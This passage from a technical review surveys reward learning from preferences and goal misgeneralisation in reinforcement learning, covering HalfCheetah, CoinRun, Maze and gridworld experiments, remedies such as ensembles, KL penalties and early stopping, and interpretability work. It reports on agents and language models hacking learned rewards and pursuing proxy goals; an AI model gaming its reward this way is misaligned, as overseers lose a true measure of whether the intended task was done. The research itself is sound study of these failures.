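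Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses a little for effort. Each reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. The researchers varied the first policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new policies on each, giving 50 new policies per setting.

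Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, the first policy became good early, so most comparisons showed good play, whereas with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. The researchers suggest that the reward models in the longer runs had learned fine distinctions among good segments but little about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with.

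However, longer training did not make new policies worse on a 10×10 grid with one goal square, even though the reward model's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps.

Another experiment used a 20×20 grid with two rooms joined by a gap two squares wide. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons included little data from it, and the reward models sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some new policies did substantially better than the first policy, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. Both environments are simple and present no new layouts.

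Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the retraining test with better results. Their method uses preferences to correct a hand-written reward, and the corrected rewards reliably trained new policies. Training for longer than usual did no harm in simulations of traffic and pandemic policy, but it eventually lowered true return in a simulation of insulin treatment. A reward can therefore pass the test at one length of training and fail at another.

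### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) examines reward models that pass the usual accuracy test but still produce bad policies. In causal confusion, a model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the training data but doesn't make it good. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

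For each task, they recorded 324 runs by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action and compared every pair, which gave 52,326 scripted preferences. They tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The last three columns show the result for the policy trained on the learned reward, followed by the result for the policy trained on the true reward.

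| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the true reward had a lower predicted return than the policy trained on the learned reward, which shows that the learned rewards were at fault. If training had merely failed to find good play, the policy trained on the true reward would have had the higher predicted return, as it did with the largest dataset in an additional test on HalfCheetah.

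In the reaching task, fast arm movements were slightly more common in high-reward states, and the policy folded the arm and spun it. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The reward model had learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head scored higher than feeding.

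Increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised success in feeding from 6% to 60%, but success in scratching stayed close to zero. In the reaching task, removing the joint angles, velocities and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. In the experiments with errors in the preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

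EPIC distances show where the models failed. In one comparison, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded runs (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the play produced by policy training (0.707, the value for uncorrelated rewards, against 0.598).

The reward model's input also has to include whatever the preferences depend on. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the feeding task, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of runs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% without that information. Reward models that take one screen at a time as input could have the same problem in games where the judge's preference depends on something not shown on that screen.

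### Fresh policies on fresh levels

Unlike Atari games, with their identical layouts, generated levels make it possible to vary the policy and the levels separately.

| Policy | Levels | Likely meaning of a poor true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alongside the reward model | The same levels | The reward or the training failed from the start |
| Trained alongside the reward model | Fresh levels, for testing only | The policy generalises badly |
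| New, trained from scratch | The same levels | The reward guided only the first policy |
| New, trained from scratch | Fresh levels, for training | The reward model misjudges unfamiliar levels |

The last reading holds only if the other tests went well and a control policy trained on the true reward does well on the same fresh levels. The poor policies in the 2020 camp study don't show which of these cases applies. Sestini and colleagues ran the last test successfully in small gridworlds, with a reward learned from demonstrations rather than preferences.

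A thorough version is feasible. Training five new policies for each of ten reward models, as in the HalfCheetah experiment, would take about 150 GPU hours for one Procgen game in the easy setting (50 policies at 3 GPU hours each), plus the time for the reward models.

Two studies use a similar design with preferences. For *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six MiniGrid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water indicates success, but an agent can calm the water by standing still anywhere. In the other three, the position or colour of the goal follows a pattern in 90% of training levels but not in testing. The researchers trained a reward model on existing recordings and then a policy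 on the reward model, with five seeds for each task. Results depended mostly on how many of the five reward models had learned to reward the misleading cue.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a reward model learned from the preferences of the language model GPT-4 Turbo in Procgen's Maze. They first trained an agent on the true reward for 50 million steps, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. They then recorded 158 episodes with the cheese placed anywhere, and GPT-4 Turbo compared 1,800 pairs of these episodes using text descriptions of the maze and the route. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the second episode in 56% of pairs, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

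The agent trained for another 25 million steps on this learned reward, again with the cheese in its usual region. It still reached the cheese on every training level. For seven sizes of the training region, it did better than an agent that had continued with the true reward when both were tested with the cheese anywhere. For the other sizes, it did about as well. This shows that a learned reward can usefully redirect a capable agent in generated mazes, but not that it could train a new one, because two-thirds of the training had used the true reward and the preferences came from the same kind of levels as the final test.

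### New preferences on the current policy's play

The most direct remedy is to keep comparing clips of the current policy's behaviour. This worked in Atari, but it requires a judge to be available throughout training. It failed in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues. They recorded ten runs of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and continued training both the reward network and the policy network. After 50 repetitions, the policies still performed poorly, even though the reward network's accuracy had stayed high.

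Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested several methods with scripted preferences on four tasks known for reward hacking. Policies trained with the standard method of learning a reward from scratch sometimes got worse as more preferences arrived, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. Their own method keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction g:

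r_new = r_written + g

The judge compares play by the current policy with play by a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of a human driver. Training keeps g near zero where the written reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where it did not, training lowers the worse run's score rather than raising the better run's. The method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, with three seeds each, and generally needed fewer preferences. It requires a written reward to repair, which a study of purely learned rewards won't have. The choice of reference policy matters less, since even a random one worked.

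For language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on newly discovered faults did not prevent reward hacking in counselling and creative writing tasks.

Choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. *UBP2* (2026) selects pairs with high but uncertain predicted reward, where a policy is likely to exploit an error. It succeeded earlier than the alternatives in most of its tasks. Chen and colleagues instead had the judge place each new recording in a single ranking, starting with those expected to be most informative. This raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in their task with lava and a glass of water. But it hardly helped when the agent had to find a door whose position had changed, and the statistical evidence was modest.

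### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same preferences, and the policy trains on their average prediction. If one of five networks wrongly gives an unfamiliar state 10 points and the other four give it 0, the average is only 2. In the two-room grid of McKinney and colleagues, an ensemble of five removed the retraining failures, and every new policy did at least as well as the first one. The ensemble hardly changed the first policy's performance, so an experimenter who tested only that policy would have missed the benefit.

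Ensembles need no additional labels, but training and running five networks takes about five times the computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less computation because the members share most of one network. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that language-model ensembles work better when the members are pretrained separately. Even separately pretrained ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members have some faults in common. In CoinRun, for example, no member could learn from ordinary levels whether the reward is for reaching the coin or the end wall.

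### Penalties for leaving the data

Another remedy subtracts a penalty when the policy moves away from familiar behaviour. A common version compares the policy π with a reference policy π_ref and trains on

r̂(s, a) − λ ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

where r̂ is the learned reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised the probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.9 and λ is 0.1, taking the action costs 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.22. The average of the logarithm over the policy's actions is the KL divergence.

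This penalty takes little computation and is common in language-model training, where the reference policy is already good. It also limits improvement, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that such constraints often leave part of a model's potential unused. In the four tasks Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied, the reference policies were weak, and similar penalties did worse than correcting the reward.

Tien and colleagues tried a penalty based on states as well as actions. They trained a network to distinguish the recorded runs from the play of a policy trained on the learned reward, then used its output to penalise unfamiliar behaviour. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the policies exploited errors in this network too. In games with generated levels, a network trained on old levels may also treat a new layout as unfamiliar even when the agent plays correctly. The penalty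 would then discourage good play on the new levels, where the experimenter wants to test it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* proposes penalising specific faults as they appear in the policy's output, and updating the list of penalised faults during training. This allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. The method can penalise a fault only after it has appeared, and a second model has to judge every response. The experiments covered only language models, so the method's value in games is unknown.

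### Stopping early

Stopping training at the right moment would have saved the policy in the invented example, but the predicted return does not show when that is. Simple stopping rules are unreliable. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing service that trains many language models at once, some of which hack their rewards. Rules that stopped runs at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off either flagged 65% of healthy runs or missed more than half of the hacking ones.

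A better signal has to come from outside the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using human judgements that are not used in training. In a game, a judge could compare clips from successive checkpoints, and training would stop when the newer clips start to lose. Six checkpoints, with 50 comparisons between each neighbouring pair, would require 250 comparisons. These would take about 20 minutes at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for short clips. The clips should come from both training levels and unseen levels, because the policy may start to exploit the reward model earlier on one set.

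## Testing whether the policy learned the intended goal

To test whether a policy learned the intended goal or a proxy, an experimenter has to build levels where the two lead to different behaviour, because only those levels can show which one it learned. The agents in the main experiments on this question trained on the game's true reward, so their failures are goal misgeneralisation rather than reward hacking.

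### The procedure

The experimenter first looks for a feature that accompanies reward in every training level without being the reason for it. The obvious candidates are features the generator never varies, such as the wall beside every coin in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such a proxy most readily if it is simpler to recognise than the intended goal or if the agent encounters it more often than the reward. The training levels also have to vary enough to teach real skill, because an agent that has memorised a few routes will fail on changed levels whatever its goal.

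Next, the experimenter edits the generator to separate the feature from the reward and changes nothing else. If the edit also makes the game harder or the screen unfamiliar, the agent may fail for lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that fails in this way when it receives images with altered contrast.

The policy then plays the edited levels without further training, and the experimenter sorts the episodes by outcome. In CoinRun, the agent can take the coin, reach the end without it, or die or get stuck before doing either. Only reaching the end without the coin is a competent failure. Average return doesn't distinguish competent failures from other failures, because every episode without the coin earns 0. The rate of competent failures can also mislead if reported alone, since an agent that often dies early has fewer chances to run past the coin.

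Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measure the policy's return on ordinary levels, to confirm that it can still play, and calculate what it would have earned on the distinguishing levels if the proxy goal had been rewarded. A policy that scores well on both measures but has a low true return on the distinguishing levels is pursuing the proxy. Shah and colleagues similarly require that the agent in each of their own examples behave badly in the new setting, visibly keep its skills, and score nearly perfectly on some other nontrivial task.

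### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, 200 times as many as Procgen's designers recommend for the hard setting. In new levels with the coin at a random reachable place, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels. They trained ten agents from different seeds, kept the best version of each, and tested it for 1,000 episodes. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agents typically ignored it and went to the end. The failure therefore also occurs with algorithms other than PPO, and training on a thousand times as many ordinary levels did not prevent it. Both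 teams found that moving the coin in training levels helped.

### Coins taken by accident

An agent running through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so one that collects it in half the levels may be seeking it some of the time or not at all. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often a policy would collect an invisible coin. Even when trained only on levels with the coin at the end, their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so seeing the coin may have influenced them slightly.

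Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference in *CoinRun* with another baseline. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. The agent took the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance if the crude policy played a similar number of levels, but it comes from a single trained agent.

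The difference would be small even if it came entirely from seeking the coin. Suppose the agent deliberately sought and reached the coin in a share s of levels and otherwise did as well as the crude policy. Then

0.5913 = s + (1 − s) × 0.5550,

which gives s = 0.08, or about one level in twelve.

Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent wasn't seeking the coin but had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends, so it survived longer than the crude policy and passed more coins. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is visible behind it. The researchers work with a company that was presenting its own proprietary remedy, but their explanation makes the original failure look more complete.

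The explanation applies less well to the invisible-coin baseline, which is meant to represent an agent that differs only in ignoring the coin. The cleanest comparison tests the same agent with the coin visible and then invisible. When Shah and colleagues did this, the agent earned nearly identical rewards. Some agents may still respond weakly to a displaced coin, but none of these measurements suggests that the coin was their main target.

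### Maze with the cheese moved

In their first Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. This proxy is harder to pursue than the one in CoinRun, because the agents had to find a different route through each maze rather than press one direction.

Agents trained with slightly more variety behaved less consistently. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one such agent from the same project, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside this region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Procgen mazes have only one route between any two squares, so an agent heading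 for the corner would not pick up the cheese on the way. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from where the routes split to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing the cheese would have been right in 71.4%. Even after accounting for the number of steps along the route, the researchers found that the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that this network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

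### A yellow gem or a red line

The second Maze experiment removed position as a clue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in each maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). If the designers had meant "collect lines", the agent was pursuing the wrong goal. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 81% to 94%, but the larger uncertainty is whether another agent would make the same choice.

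Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image to 64×64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. The gem and the line were also slightly different yellows. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes.

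The researchers also measured how often an agent touched an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first in about 20% of runs, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a complete preference for it.

Most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line to the gem. The likely reason is that digital images store separate red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line from either value. Its random seed influences which one it uses. In a test on black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference.

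The choice of red or green explained much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour over shape. Each agent's preference between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

A study with one or two training runs could mistake the result of one seed for a general tendency. The tendency can also differ between versions of the task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in 8×8 mazes and found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour. The images were 128×128 pixels, which may have made the shapes easier to recognise.

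Earlier training can also affect which goal a policy pursues. Brown and Young trained some agents on one target and then on another, for 3 million steps each, and the agents still favoured features of the first target after the second stage. A policy trained first on the true reward and then on a learned one, as in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment in Maze, could also keep part of its earlier goal. Testing the policy before and after the second stage, on levels that distinguish between possible goals, would show which behaviour the learned reward had changed.

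### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues also modified Heist so that the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test levels, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Half of the keys were useless, and fetching them delayed the reward. The game displays collected keys in the top right of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach this display.

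During training, the agent was rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys, so its experience contained the information it needed to distinguish them. It still learned to value keys for themselves, perhaps because it came across keys more often than it opened chests.

The proxy goal is also harder to define than in CoinRun, since the agent opens some chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the average number of keys the agent was carrying as a rough measure. Their distinguishing levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably giving too much priority to collecting them.

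### The policy and the value function learn different proxies

PPO trains the policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). Langosco and colleagues tested whether both had learned the same proxy in CoinRun. They compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted a much higher value at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

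They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the policy had the same target, the agent should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. The agent continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%.

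The critic had thus learned something like "be at the wall" and the policy something like "move right". The two could differ because PPO uses the critic to train the policy but not to choose actions. In every training level, moving right led to the wall, so the two proxies never conflicted. An experimenter who infers an agent's goal from its value function alone may therefore get the wrong answer, even if they have interpreted the value function correctly.

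### A formal definition

It isn't always clear from a video whether an agent is heading for something. Langosco and colleagues adapted a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others to make this judgement numerical. It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions. On one explanation, the path comes from an agent that is trying to earn some reward R. On the other, it comes from a device d, a fixed rule that converts each observation into an action. The probability of the path under each explanation is

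p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

where η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the weights given in advance to each possible reward and each possible device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average over its paths there, p_agt is greater than p_dev. The same calculation shows which rewards best explain the behaviour, since their share of p_agt is largest.

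The test of this method used a 20×20 gridworld. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight. The agent model took the shortest route to its goal but sometimes acted at random. A device could observe only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and every possible rule had equal weight. For both agents and devices, the calculation averaged over all rates of random action, from never to always.

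They compared four kinds of path, shown in the table with the negative logarithm of each probability. A smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
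| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies all four as intended. For the agent that goes to the old position, the difference is 15.9, which makes the path about eight million (e^15.9) times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The device explanation fits the wandering path slightly better, so the method counts that path as a loss of capability.

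This tests the definition rather than trained agents, because a program generated all the paths to imitate the four kinds of behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games and that sensible weights for all possible rewards are hard to choose. They did not apply the calculation to CoinRun or Maze, where the evidence is still counted outcomes and a plausible description of the proxy.

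### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal signals. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent that was trained for about 2 billion steps and failed only about 1 in 200 levels. They grouped the signals in one layer into features, looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly, and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the predicted value. Some features responded to coins, and others to enemies, circular saws or walls.

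In one case, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. The shape happened to be next to a wall.

The researchers tested their interpretation of the network by editing its weights to suppress the feature that detected saws. Deaths from saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made saws invisible to the original network, saws killed it in 32.20% of levels. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect saws.

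In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always near the end, so a coin feature that raises the predicted value would be useful whether the network had learned to get the coin or only to reach the end. When Langosco and colleagues separated the two, they found that the coin no longer affected their agent's value function. A feature's role on training levels therefore does not establish which goal the agent will pursue on levels where the coin and the end are apart.

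The variety of the training levels also affected how interpretable the network's features were. Hilton and colleagues rated few features as interpretable in most of their assessments when the network had trained on only 100 levels, but rated most as interpretable when it had trained on 100,000. They suggest that networks form clear features for things that vary in training. They call this idea highly unproven, partly because the ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

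Mini and colleagues steered their Maze agent by changing its internal signals. About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. They replaced the signals in these 11 channels with signals from another maze. The agent's most probable action where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

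Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. This suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

The researchers also recorded the layer's signals in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent played. The agent often behaved as if the cheese were absent, but adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. They used a similar difference for the top right corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Cheese and the corner therefore have partly separate effects in the network, though the researchers can control them only imperfectly.

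Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy in the form of a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to the observation to choose an action. In a small gridworld with lava, the tree showed that the policy had not captured the task, and tests with the goal or lava moved confirmed this. The study calls this goal misgeneralisation, but the agent got stuck in the changed levels, which is closer to a loss of capability under the definitions used by both Langosco's and Shah's teams.

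### Was any goal specified?

A common objection to these experiments is that training never specified which goal the designers meant. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to take the coin or to go to the end. An agent that learns to go to the end has learned a goal that fits its training, and it is wrong only by the experimenter's unstated intention. The objection is strongest for the test with the gem and the line, where a person given the same training might also choose the gem.

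Langosco and colleagues largely accept the premise. They write that the reward in CoinRun and Maze is underspecified, which makes the failure unavoidable unless the learning algorithm happens to favour the intended goal. They reply that real tasks have the same problem. Even if designers reward the agent correctly in every training situation, several goals can still fit those rewards, because training can't include every situation the agent will later meet.

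The same ambiguity arises when a program learns a reward from choices. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from two flights its user has booked. The user dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. Both times, she chose the only non-stop flight. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain her choices equally well, but an assistant that uses them will look for expensive night flights. To correct it, she would have to choose between two non-stop flights that differ in price or time, since more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

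Some examples, such as Keys and Chests, do not depend on perfect ambiguity. Shah and colleagues built another in a 14×14 gridworld, where the agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned nothing. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were usually worth collecting. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

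This agent had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so its experience distinguished the goals. But it had little practice in situations without monsters, and preferring shields had reduced its reward only slightly. The failure was also partial, since the agent still collected some apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

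The objection does limit what the experiments can prove. They show that a correct reward can produce a capable agent with a wrong goal, but they give little idea of how often this happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to show the failure.

### Is "goal" the right word?

Others object to the word "goal" because the CoinRun agent may have only a habit of moving right and reflexes for jumping over obstacles. Its behaviour at the permeable wall fits this description well, because an agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level would have had a reason to stop.

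Both teams say they use the word "goal" only to describe behaviour. Shah and colleagues define an agent as having a goal in a given setting if it performs some task well there, and as capable of a task if a little further training would enable it to perform that task. Both teams also distinguish their claim from the stronger claim that a network contains a search process with its own objective.

The formal definition doesn't settle whether the policy has a goal either, because the answer depends on which devices the definition allows. In the gridworld, a quarter of the devices go right whenever the square ahead is empty, but fewer than 20 of about 400 possible goals would send an agent straight along its row to the right. By this rough calculation, a long straight run to the right is several times more probable under the device explanation, so a policy that only moves right would not count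 as having a goal in the gridworld. CoinRun requires well-timed jumps that such simple devices can't perform, but devices that observed more of the screen could perform them.

For CoinRun, "moves right and avoids hazards" is the safer description of the agent's behaviour. It explains the main results, but not why the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted. The behaviour still counts as the kind of failure the researchers had in mind, since the agent acts skilfully but misses the coin. The word "goal" is more useful in Maze, where an agent that reaches the same corner by a new route each time is hard to describe as repeating a movement. Mini and colleagues could also redirect their agent by changing its internal record of where the cheese was.

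Brown and Young tested whether agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach particular objects, then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, including colours and shapes it had never seen. If an agent has stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

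Training did not require such consistency, since each of these agents had encountered only one object at a time. The result makes it reasonable to say that the agents preferred some objects to others. It doesn't show that they planned or represented a goal, because a network that moved towards whichever object activated it more strongly would also make consistent choices.

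## Changing the training so that the wrong goal fails

An agent keeps a proxy goal through training only if pursuing it loses little or no reward during training. The simplest remedy is to add distinguishing levels to the training, so that pursuing the proxy sometimes loses reward. In some games a small share of these levels is enough, while in others ordinary training has little effect on the wrong goal until they are fairly common. More elaborate methods search for the rare distinguishing levels and repeat them, or try to correct the agent after training.

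### Mixing in distinguishing levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin was placed randomly instead of beside the end wall. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels ran past displaced coins much less often than agents trained with none. Higher percentages reduced the failure further.

Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere in the level.

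A similar change worked less well in Maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was an imperfect proxy even with smaller regions.

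The layout of the two games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent can run right until it sees a coin and then take it. This works wherever the coin is, because the agent passes every part of the level on its way. A Maze agent can go to the top right and then look for the cheese, which works on every training level but fails when the cheese is near the bottom left.

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the necessary share in three gridworlds modelled on the earlier experiments. Each is a 13×13 grid in which any square may be a wall.

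- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. Ordinary levels have the cheese in the top left corner, and distinguishing levels have it anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a random square on ordinary levels but have separate positions on distinguishing ones. Reaching either object ends the episode, and only the cheese earns a point.
- In Keys and Chests, each chest earns a point and uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

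The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training needed about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones.

### Why the shares differ

The 2% figure for CoinRun is not a threshold in the same sense. Langosco and colleagues did not test lower shares of randomly placed coins, so a smaller share might also have helped. Higher shares helped more, so eliminating the failure would have taken more than 2%.

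The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations. The gridworld agents receive a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they marked the dish only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The 1% figure is therefore partly a result of marking the dish six times.

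Training time also matters. The researchers trained most agents in the two cheese games for 200 million steps. When they continued ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped following the dish. As that share fell below 0.1%, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

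A share measured in one game is therefore a poor guide to the share in another. An experimenter has to measure it again after changing the game, the images or the length of training.

### When a proxy-seeking policy can pass

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which introduced these gridworlds, also describes the problem mathematically, using a true goal R and a proxy goal R̃. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for R̃ is also best for R. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for R̃ falls more than C short of the best return under R.

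The second definition requires only one such policy. Suppose walls seal off the corner in Cheese in the Corner, but the mouse can still reach the cheese. Every policy then earns 0 under the proxy goal, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that avoids the cheese. The level is therefore distinguishing, although some proxy-seeking policies would still reach the cheese.

A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

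Let V(π, Λ) be the average true return of policy π on a mixture of levels Λ, and V*(Λ) the best achievable average. The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. Since real training never finds the exact optimum, the paper assumes training stops at a policy within a small tolerance ε of the best.

Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

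V(π, training) ≥ V*(training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC

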